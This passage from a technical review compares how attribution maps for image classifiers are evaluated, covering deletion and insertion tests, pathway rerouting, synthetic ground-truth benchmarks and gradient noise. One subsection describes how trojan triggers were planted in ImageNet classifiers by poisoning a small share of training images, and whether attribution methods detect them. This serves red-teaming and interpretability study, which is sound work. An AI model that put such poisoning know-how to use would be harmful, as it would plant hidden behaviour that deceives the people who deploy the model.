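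Their proof that this can happen uses only two pixels. The first always equals the label, and the second is random and unrelated to it. Suppose one network relies on the first pixel and another on the second, and each map correctly marks the pixel its network used. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about which network it came from, but it gets a better ROAR score than the correct maps, because removing the first pixel always removes the information about the label.

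This makes Hooker and colleagues' ranking harder to interpret. They noticed that the two successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the advantage may come from removing compact areas, whether or not the network used them. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to the ROAR score rather than abandoning ROAR.

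### Hand signs and diseased leaves

Two studies used deletion and insertion to check classifiers meant for ordinary phones. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a network to recognise 38 hand signs. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained one to recognise healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. Both compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position of a feature map separately. In both, Grad-CAM++ produced tighter highlights.

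| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand signs: Grad-CAM** | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| **Hand signs: Grad-CAM++** | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| **Hand signs: random order** | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| **Leaves: Grad-CAM** | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| **Leaves: Grad-CAM++** | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| **Leaves: random order** | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Some of the hand signs differ only in how far one finger bends, so a viewer might well prefer the Grad-CAM++ maps, which fit closely around the fingers. The Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand and a little beyond, but they scored better on both tests. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the network combines evidence from the whole hand, so a highlight confined to the fingers omits part of what it uses. The Grad-CAM pixel order better predicted how this network's output would respond to these replacements, which fits that explanation.

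A third measure in the study is less informative than it seems. Ahmed and Syfullah multiplied each photograph by its map, and the network's confidence fell by 97.4 per cent on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 53.7 per cent with Grad-CAM. This measure favours broad maps by construction, since a map that marked every pixel fully would leave the photograph and the network's confidence unchanged. The maps' advantage over a random pixel order is also hard to interpret, because the maps mark smooth regions while the random order picks scattered pixels. A smooth region in a random place would have been a fairer control.

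On the leaves, the two tests gave opposite results. The maps beat the random order on insertion, but removing their top-ranked pixels lowered the probability more slowly than removing random ones. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the photograph and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of evidence behind. They treat insertion as the more informative test here. On that reading, the marked region is sufficient for the diagnosis but not necessary. The evidence for sufficiency is weak, however, because the advantage was 0.03 and the random order was run on only 50 images, compared with 200 for the maps.

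The random scores suggest another explanation. A random order should score about the same on deletion and insertion if both tests use the same baseline, as it did with the four patches. Here it scored 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion for the leaves, and 0.211 and 0.605 for the hand signs. The most likely reason is that the deletion tests filled the gaps with something other than a blur, such as a flat colour, although both papers mention only a blurred baseline. Scattered dots of flat colour would look like noise, and Mandal and colleagues found that strong noise cut their network's accuracy to 20 per cent, while blurring left it above 90 per cent until the blur was severe. So the random order may have done well on deletion because noise easily disrupts the network, and well on insertion because a blurred leaf already shows most of the disease. Neither effect would provide much evidence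 about where the maps pointed.

### Maps built to maximize the insertion score

If insertion measured faithfulness, the map with the highest possible insertion score would be the most faithful one. Zhang and McMillan tested this by constructing such maps. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), leaves the network fixed and adjusts a mask α, which is 1 where the original pixel shows and 0 where the baseline R replaces it. Values in between mix the two. For a photograph x, the optimizer minimizes

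−f(αx + (1 − α)R) + β |Σα − n|,

where f is the class logit and n is the number of pixels that the mask may keep. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes masks that keep more or fewer. EQO does this for five sizes, from 10 to 90 per cent of the image, with each smaller mask inside the next larger one. The average of the five is the attribution map.

These maps beat all others on insertion. On ImageNet they scored 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, while the best existing method scored 0.487 and 0.566. But they had the worst deletion scores in that comparison.

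Zhang and McMillan then used the method on an all-black image to explain each of the 999 classes the network had not predicted. After optimization, five convolutional networks predicted the target class in 92.8 to 100 per cent of cases, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did so in 99.5 per cent. The black image contained no evidence for any of these classes, but the baseline was a different colour, so the mask could create two-colour patterns, and the optimizer found patterns that made the network predict almost any class.

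A further test looked inside the network. For each original photograph, Zhang and McMillan took the last block of feature maps before the final classification and switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most. They stopped when the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with them on.

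If the restored pixels work through the same channels as the full photograph, ρ should be low. For existing methods it ranged from about 0.34 to 0.46. For the maps built to maximize insertion it was 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.82 on ResNet50. Switching off channels that had accounted for half of the original probability lowered these maps' scores by only about a fifth. On VGG16, switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels left ρ close to 1 for every method, so the effect depended on which channels were off.

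The partly restored image produces the right answer through parts of the network that did not produce it originally, which Zhang and McMillan call *pathway rerouting*. The map is correct that showing those pixels in that order raises the probability, but it is wrong as an account of how the network classified this photograph.

### Keeping the optimizer on the original path

Their remedy, ClipGrad, acts on the backward pass during optimization. Suppose a unit has the value 2 for the original photograph and 3 for the masked one. If the next update would raise the masked value further, ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero, but if the update would lower the value, ClipGrad lets the gradient through. It doesn't change the network's weights or forward calculation.

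There are several versions. The two-sided one stops units from moving away from their original values in either direction. A looser one only stops units that were off for the original photograph from becoming more active. A third only stops units from falling below their original values. The table gives results for VGG16 first, then ResNet50.

| | Insertion score | ρ | Black images that produced the requested class (%) |
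|---|---|---|---|
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.453, 0.563 | 0.388, 0.433 | not tested |
| **EQO, no constraint** | 0.729, 0.849 | 0.793, 0.822 | 94.7, 97.1 |
| **Two-sided** | 0.512, 0.590 | 0.360, 0.422 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| **Inactive units only** | 0.566, 0.626 | 0.423, 0.458 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| **Decreases only** | 0.557, 0.601 | 0.424, 0.413 | 95.2, 0.1 |

The first two versions lost much of the gain in insertion but still scored higher than Grad-CAM, and they almost eliminated the false answers on black images. On VGG16, the third version had a ρ close to that of ordinary methods but failed on black images almost every time, which shows why one internal check is not enough.

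ρ takes the calculation on the original photograph as its reference, but every masked image changes that calculation somewhat, and no threshold marks how much change is too much. Zhang and McMillan therefore use ρ to rank methods, not to certify any of them. The result also depends on the choice of layer, the stopping point and the decision to set channels to zero. Replacing channels with their average instead sometimes gave ratios above 1. On VGG16, ρ clearly separated the unconstrained maps from the rest across three layers and three stopping points, but on the vision transformer, a version based on image patches did not separate them from two existing methods. The study did not test baselines that keep the images realistic, which may make rerouting harder.

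### Fragmented maps and coherent ones

The maps with the best insertion scores looked bad. Zhang and McMillan took the top fifth of the pixels in each map and measured what share of them lay in the largest connected patch. For the unconstrained maps the average was 2.4 per cent, and they classed all 100 maps as fragmented. With the two-sided constraint the average was 75.7 per cent, and none of the 300 maps was fragmented. A viewer who chose the coherent maps over the scattered ones would have reached the same result as the internal tests.

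This gives limited support to judging maps by appearance. The same optimizer ran with and without a constraint, so the scatter had a known cause, but in other methods it has other causes. Plain gradient and integrated gradients maps are also speckled, and their ρ values, from 0.34 to 0.36, were among the lowest in the study. Those values deserve some caution because both methods had low insertion scores to begin with, but they don't suggest that speckle is a sign of rerouting.

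Other maps looked plausible but failed the black-image test. On VGG16 and an older network, AlexNet, the version of ClipGrad that blocked only decreases produced maps that emphasised edges, and viewers have often taken such maps for good explanations. It failed the test on only these two networks, at 95.2 and 93.8 per cent. Zhang and McMillan use coherence only as an additional check on whether a map is stable.

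### Attribution without a picture

Researchers also apply attribution methods to features inside language models, where there is no image to look at. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested how well this works with SHAP, a widely used way of computing Shapley values. They applied it to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, together with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a list of 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text. The main comparison used 116 of these features.

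Xie and Al-Moubayed first trained small classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's importance to the classifier. To see what a feature did in GPT-2 itself, they changed the feature's value and measured how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted.

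The three methods agreed with each other fairly well when they explained the non-linear classifier, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.20 to 0.28. None of them predicted better than chance whether a feature would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". A user with no picture to judge might therefore be wrongly reassured by agreement between methods. For the linear classifier, the correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.41 for the raw weights and −0.05 for SHAP.

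The comparison has a weakness similar to ROAR's. The methods explained the small classifier, but the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. A feature can matter to one and not the other, so SHAP could have described the classifier perfectly and still correlated poorly with the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this deliberately, because users want to know about the language model. Their result is therefore clearer evidence against explaining a model through a separate classifier than against SHAP. It also comes from one small model, one layer and one task.

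Xie and Al-Moubayed then edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change, and tested whether the scores singled out the features whose activity had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52 per cent, barely above chance, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of those sentences. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features by amounts too small for the methods to detect.

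## Tests in which the relevant evidence is known

When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause to a sentence, they knew what had caused the change in GPT-2's behaviour. Image researchers can similarly build the data or the network so that they know in advance which pixels matter. Yona and Greenfeld's joined photographs of an espresso and a baboon are a small example.

On an ordinary photograph of a horse, a localization score, the share of the map's attribution that falls inside a person's outline of the horse, measures only plausibility. But if only one region of an image can affect the output, any attribution outside that region is an error, whatever the viewer expected.

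Suppose a tester arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid and wires the horse logit so that it receives signals only from the top left cell. An attribution method places 60 per cent of its positive scores in that cell, 25 per cent in the bottom right cell and the rest in the other two. The localization score is

L = positive attribution in the cell / positive attribution in the whole grid = 0.60.

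A map that spread its scores evenly would get 0.25, so this one achieves (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 47 per cent, of the possible improvement from chance to a perfect score. The remaining 40 per cent of its attribution lies on pixels that cannot change the logit. This is a mistake whether the tester uses the gradient, the drop on removal or the Shapley value, because all three assign zero to such pixels. If the network processed the whole grid together, the same map might be entirely correct, because the bottom right photograph could contain something that raises the horse logit.

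Designs of this kind differ in how firmly they establish which region matters. The weakest control only the data.

### Evidence planted in the data

For *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek generated 10,000 pictures of three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface. Each picture comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A network trained on pictures and questions of this type answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. The background is the same everywhere and carries no information. If a new question about the same picture concerns a different object, the map should move to that object.

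One measure was the share of each map's total attribution that fell on the target object. Another was the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lay on the object, where n is the number of pixels in the object.

| Method | Attribution on the target | Top pixels on the target | Attribution on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LRP** | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
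| **Guided backpropagation** | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| **Plain gradient** | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| **Gradient times input** | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

These results nearly reverse those of the original randomization tests, which the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomization is too far removed from the actual prediction to compare methods precisely. The network's design may also explain the reversal. In an ordinary classifier, the choice of class enters only at the last layer, after the network has processed the image the same way for every class. In this network, the question enters halfway through and changes which units are active. Guided backpropagation passes signals only through active units, so its maps can reflect the question even if they cannot reflect the choice of class.

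Some of the reversal also comes from how the comparison was run. Grad-CAM's coarse maps spill over the edges of small objects. When the target was larger than 1,000 pixels, the share of Grad-CAM's top pixels that fell on it rose from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the plain gradient. The same masks were also used both to choose each method's settings and to score it. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a grey baseline close to the background colour, but only 0.27 with a black one. Samek co-invented LRP, which ranked first, although every method could be tuned.

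The masks record where the evidence is in the data, which may differ from what the network uses. To check, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which can only be answered from the target object. The scores hardly changed, and they concluded that the network mainly relies on the target. That reasoning is circular because it relies on the maps, which the test is supposed to judge. The network's accuracy on colour questions shows that it uses some of the target's pixels. But the network combines information from every pair of positions in the image, so other objects may also affect its answer. For questions about shape, it might use shadows, which Arras and colleagues acknowledge the masks leave out.

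A newer benchmark makes a similar assumption. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures, using the same backgrounds for every class. Because their networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on new backgrounds, the researchers infer that the networks classify by the shape alone and that any attribution to the background is an error. But a network may well distinguish an empty circle from a filled one by what is inside the outline, which for an empty circle is only background.

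Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, showed that a highly accurate network can ignore some of the evidence planted in its images. In their example, the designers intended objects in the centre and at the edge of the picture to determine the label, but a trained network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would leave the centre blank and so would lose marks on a test based on the designers' intentions. Zhang and colleagues link this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models are equally accurate but use different information. *XAI-Units* (2025) cites the same effect as its reason for pairing synthetic data with handmade models.

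### Objects pasted on scenes

Before testing any maps in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) checked which image content their networks needed. They made 100,000 images by pasting cut-out objects from ten classes at random places in photographs of ten kinds of scene, pairing every object class with every scene class. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

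| Test images | Object network, accuracy (%) | Scene network, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Object and scene** | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| **Scene only** | 9.7 | 95.5 |
| **Object on grey** | 93.1 | 9.8 |

With ten classes, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Each network therefore needs its own kind of evidence and does well without the other kind. Yang and Kim claim only that a pasted dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network, not that they know how much any pixel matters, so a good method should give the dog a higher score when it explains the object network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the pixel-based methods, while guided backpropagation tended to give similar scores for both networks.

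They also varied how useful the dog was for recognising a scene. In one set of training images for the scene network, a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene. Removing it at test time cut the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them cut the accuracy only from 95 to 93 per cent. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in its usefulness, while those of the other pixel-based methods changed much less. The guided backpropagation maps showed the dog's outline throughout.

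Yang and Kim added a picture of a dog to a scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's logits were almost the same with and without it. Even so, every method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave that region noticeably more attribution when the dog was added, in more than 80 per cent of the images. The resulting maps look plausible, so a viewer would wrongly assume that the dog had influenced the answer.

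The accuracy check applies to whole sets of images, so it does not show what the object network used in one particular picture. The network might have used only the dog's head, or the sharp edge where the cut-out meets the scene.

### Planted triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden association that makes a network give a chosen answer when a trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted several in ImageNet classifiers by altering a small share of the training images. For each trigger of the simplest type, they added a small patch to one in every 3,000 images and changed those images' labels. Afterwards, a smiley face placed anywhere in a test image produced the answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time, and a clownfish patch produced "albatross" 93.3 per cent of the time. A photograph of a horse would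 normally get neither answer, so the patch changes the decision.

Casper and colleagues then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images containing these patches, on two networks, and correlated each map with the area of the patch. Like Adebayo and colleagues, they included an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion consistently did better than the edge detector. Occlusion slides a blank square across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. The plain gradient and LIME did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did not. LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs.

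This is a poor result on a fairly easy task. The task is easy because networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, and because the test gives each method an image that already contains the trigger. An engineer looking for an unknown fault may not have such an image.

A faithful map can still have a low correlation. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes, a faithful map marks only the eyes and correlates poorly with the whole square. Occlusion produces block-shaped maps, which suit a square target. Two of the four patches work only on one kind of photograph. A green star, for example, produces "orangutan" only on pictures of wallets, so a faithful map should mark the wallet as well, but the mask excludes it.

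*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses triggers as known evidence and proposes criteria for reliable benchmarks.

### Measuring each part in the trained network

FunnyBirds, a collection of synthetic bird images by Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth, lets a tester measure which parts of an image matter to a network instead of assuming it. A bird's combination of parts, such as its beak, wings and tail, determines its class. To measure a part's importance, the tester removes it, fills in the background behind it and records how much the network's score drops. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the network has already seen images like the altered ones.

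*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extended the idea to black-and-white silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. On the silhouettes, no method closely matched the measured importances. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored 0.38 and LIME scored 0.29, where 1 is a perfect overlap. LIME did better than integrated gradients on a measure of whether relevant pixels outrank random ones. It scored 0.93, while integrated gradients scored 0.51, about the level of chance.

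The reference values come from the network itself, which is an improvement on masks drawn from the data. But they measure relevance in only one sense, the drop on removal, which was almost zero for both the head and the body in the small horse model.

The choice of reference can also determine which method scores highest. For the tables of numbers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance as the change in output when the feature falls by one hundredth of its range. For such a small step, the change is almost proportional to the gradient. The plain gradient scored 0.98 and integrated gradients 0.64, but much of that gap comes from the definition.

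### Cutting the connections

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built a grid like the one in the opening example. In an older test, the grid pointing game, one network processes all four photographs together, so features of a dog in one cell can raise the logit for the breed shown in another. Their version, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own final classifier, so nothing outside a cell can affect that cell's logits. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right cells to detect methods that mark anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

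The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all scored close to 100 per cent. The design almost guarantees this, because no backward signal can reach a cell that has no connection to the logit. Guided backpropagation could copy every edge in the connected photograph and still get a perfect score. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot show whether the attribution inside the connected cell is right.

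Grad-CAM marked both copies of the repeated class, although only the copy in the top left cell could affect the logit. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one feature map has the value 1 in the two cells containing that class and 0 in the others, and the gradient is 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by the average gradient, so both cells get the same positive value.

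| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature map** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| **Gradient** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| **Grad-CAM** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Gradient times feature map, cell by cell** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, which gives 0.25, and multiplies the whole feature map by that number. Averaging discards the gradient's information about position. Layer-CAM, a variant that does not average, avoided the error. If both cells showed horses, most viewers would find the Grad-CAM map entirely sensible even though half of it would be wrong.

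In the grid pointing game, where the network processes the whole grid, Grad-CAM did much better than the pixel-level methods, whose positive scores fell outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it. But Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is an easier task. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied them to that same part. Differences between methods at their usual settings are therefore partly due to the layer at which each is applied.

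### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues went further and set every weight of the network themselves. In their main task, a picture contains patches of several colours on a dark background, and the network has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. To recognise a colour, it first needs to recognise individual brightness values. For whole numbers,

A_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

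equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The expression I_N(x) = ReLU(A_{N−1}(x) − A_N(x)) therefore equals 1 only if x is exactly N. A pixel with values (r, g, b) matches the colour (R, G, B) if

ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2) = 1.

The sum is 3 − 2 = 1 when three values match and 0 when two match. The later layers count the matching pixels for each colour and use the counts as logits. In a picture with 500 orange pixels and 300 blue ones, every orange pixel adds 1 to the orange logit, every blue pixel lowers the probability of orange, and background pixels affect neither. Unlike DiFull, this design also establishes which pixels matter *within* a region, and by how much.

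Zhang and colleagues scored each map by combining the share of its attribution that lies on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels it covers. A method passed if the score was at least 0.5.

Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed with pure black, (0, 0, 0), a difference most people would hardly notice. With a black baseline, though, integrated gradients may have measured something different from what the mask encodes. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often failed to distinguish support for a colour from evidence against it. LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the picture into segments. Grad-CAM passed for pixels that support the answer, after Zhang and colleagues smoothed the mask to allow for its coarse maps.

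The drawback of this certainty is that the network is unusual. It has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, but it responds to a few exact colours and not to similar ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network.

### Whether the results carry over

The rankings of attribution methods differ between controlled tests. Grad-CAM was the best pixel-based method on pasted objects, the worst on questions about synthetic scenes, wrong about the repeated class in DiFull, and good enough in AttributionLab. The tests differ in the size of the evidence, the layer being explained and the definition of relevance, so none of their rankings is a sound basis for choosing a method for another use, such as explaining a network that analyzes X-rays.

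Failures are more informative than passes. Yang and Kim say that good results on their images don't guarantee good results on natural ones, but that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a method is faithful for a whole class of networks. That is logically correct, but a developer still needs to know whether the counterexample is relevant to an ordinary network. This is easier to judge when the cause of the failure is known. For example, Grad-CAM averages away position in any convolutional network, whereas a failure caused by AttributionLab's exact colour matching might occur nowhere else. Zhang and colleagues also showed maps from a trained VGG16 that seemed to have the same faults, but nobody knows the correct maps for that network, so they were again judging by eye.

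Researchers can also use controlled tests to check the removal tests they run on ordinary photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues checked average drop, the loss of confidence that Ahmed and Syfullah had measured after multiplying each photograph by its map. Of the measures they compared, average drop agreed least with the known evidence, both on their shapes and on FunnyBirds. On ImageNet photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well on average drop as real attribution maps did. The same map scored low on ROAD, which fills removed pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. ROAD also agreed better with the known evidence than average drop did.

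Zhang and colleagues compared the ranking of methods from each removal test with the ranking from their hand-built network. They used the network as described, then added channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. Adding the channels lowered the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.47 for deletion and from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion. A tester can switch such responses off in a hand-built network but not in a trained one.

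## Noisy gradients, sharp gradients and adversarial training

The plain gradient map of an ordinary classifier is mostly speckle, even for a photograph with one obvious subject. Researchers have removed the speckle by averaging maps, training the network differently, and changing the path along which they collect gradients. If the speckle is a fault of the attribution method, removing it should bring the map closer to what the network uses. But if the network responds to those scattered pixels, a cleaner map looks better but shows less accurately what the network uses.

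### The case that speckle is an artefact

SmoothGrad is based on the observation that gradients can differ sharply between nearly identical images, so the gradient at a single image may mean little. Smilkov and colleagues tracked one pixel's derivatives along a path between two such images. The Derivatives changed by large amounts, even relative to the largest value in the whole gradient, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Ordinary training does not make derivatives vary smoothly, and a ReLU network has kinks where its slope jumps.

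In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show that a network's slope can change greatly while its output barely changes. They add a tiny, rapid oscillation to the loss, the error measure used in training, but the same method works on any score. For example, adding 0.001 sin(10,000x) to the score S = 2x changes the score by at most 0.001, but the slope becomes 2 + 10 cos(10,000x), which ranges from −8 to 12. Averaging the slope over nearby values of x cancels the cosine and gives back the 2. SmoothGrad works in the same way when it averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

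Sarpong and Commey point out that with signed scores this average estimates the exact gradient of a different function, the network's score averaged over noisy images. In the ripple example the two functions are almost identical, so the averaging loses almost nothing. But SmoothGrad's noise could also wipe out fine patterns that a real network depends on, and the smooth map would then describe the averaged function rather than the network itself.

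The original evidence did not distinguish between these possibilities. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They acknowledged that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the main reason to think that some of the apparent noise is real signal. They define a feature as any function f of the image x. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, meaning that it predicts the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the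 label in ordinary photographs, but a change too small for a person to notice can reverse its prediction.

To find out whether such features exist, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and picked a new class for each. They altered each photograph very slightly until a standard network assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it with that class. A person would see dogs, ships and frogs with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

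When the new classes were picked at random, the network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will get ordinary dogs wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent, so the network must have learned a good deal from the invisible alterations.

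Ilyas and colleagues conclude that attribution methods such as SmoothGrad, which impose a human preference on the explanation, hide predictive features that standard networks use. They argue that as long as networks rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, so the problem has to be addressed in training.

The experiment is strong evidence that networks use patterns people cannot see, but weaker evidence about any particular speckled map, because nobody matched the speckles to the patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn non-robust features but argues that some adversarial images instead exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. A gradient could reflect both. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to its own maps but says it is uncertain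 whether the noise encodes real features or comes from the method.

Measuring the noise does not settle the matter either. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that scrambling a map's pixels does not change measures of how concentrated its scores are. File-compression measures do change, but they do not distinguish noise from legitimate fine detail. The paper prefers a measure of the variation that has no spatial structure. This measure detects scatter, but a faithful map of a network that relied on scattered pixels would also count as noisy.

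### Keeping the top pixels or the bottom ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind every gradient map, that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They adapted the remove-and-retrain test, ROAR. For each image they kept only the k per cent of pixels with the largest gradients, set the rest to zero, and trained a new network of the same design on the results. They did the same with the k per cent that had the smallest gradients, and compared the two:

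DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% − accuracy with only the bottom k%.

If the new networks reach 70 and 55 per cent, the score is +15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the lowest-ranked pixels are better for telling the classes apart than the highest-ranked ones.

For standard ResNets, a common type of deep convolutional network, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40 per cent. This held for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. Simple fully connected networks instead scored above zero on photographs of house numbers and about the same as a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. Three other convolutional designs scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the pixels kept.

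Shah and colleagues then repeated the test on adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most raises the network's error, within a fixed size limit, and trains the network on the altered image. The gradients of these networks scored above zero at every k below 100 per cent. Allowing larger changes during training raised the score, and the three other designs rose to about 15 points. People had already noticed that robust networks have clearer gradient maps, and on this test those maps also ranked the pixels better.

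Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR shares ROAR's main weakness, which is that the retrained network may use different evidence from the original. Compact maps may also have an advantage, as they did in ROAR, because a map that marks one whole object leaves little of it among the lowest-ranked pixels. Without retraining, the ResNets showed the same contrast, but both the standard and the robust fully connected networks scored above zero. Because of such doubts, the team also built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was.

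### A digit next to an uninformative patch

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains a line pattern of a square with diagonals. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the patterned block left almost every prediction unchanged.

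The standard networks' gradient maps nevertheless marked both blocks, while the robust networks' maps marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard networks' gradients marked places where the evidence appears in *other* images, which they call feature leakage. When they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top, the standard networks' maps marked only the digit. The stray marks did not appear to be left over from the random initial weights, since the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

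Cleaner attribution methods did not stop the leakage in this experiment. With standard networks, SmoothGrad at three noise levels, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion all marked the patterned block. With robust networks, they all marked only the digit, except for LRP on the ResNet.

### Ten coordinates

A smaller version of the dataset shows where leakage comes from. Each "image" has ten coordinates. One of the first five equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero, so the last five never carry any signal.

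Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. Among the solutions that separate the classes by the widest possible margin, there is one whose gradient has exactly the same size at every position that *could* carry the signal, and is zero at every position that never does. Apart from scaling, for this dataset it computes

f(x) = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), where s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

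Since the network only sees the sum, its slope is the same for all five coordinates, wherever the signal happens to be.

The team could not derive the corresponding solution for adversarial training, but they conjectured one. Rescaled, it is

f(x) = Σ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)],

summed over the first five coordinates. Each coordinate now has its own threshold and has no effect until it passes one third in either direction. The table shows both gradients for an image with its signal in the third coordinate.

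| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ to x₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gradient, standard network** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Gradient, robust network** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

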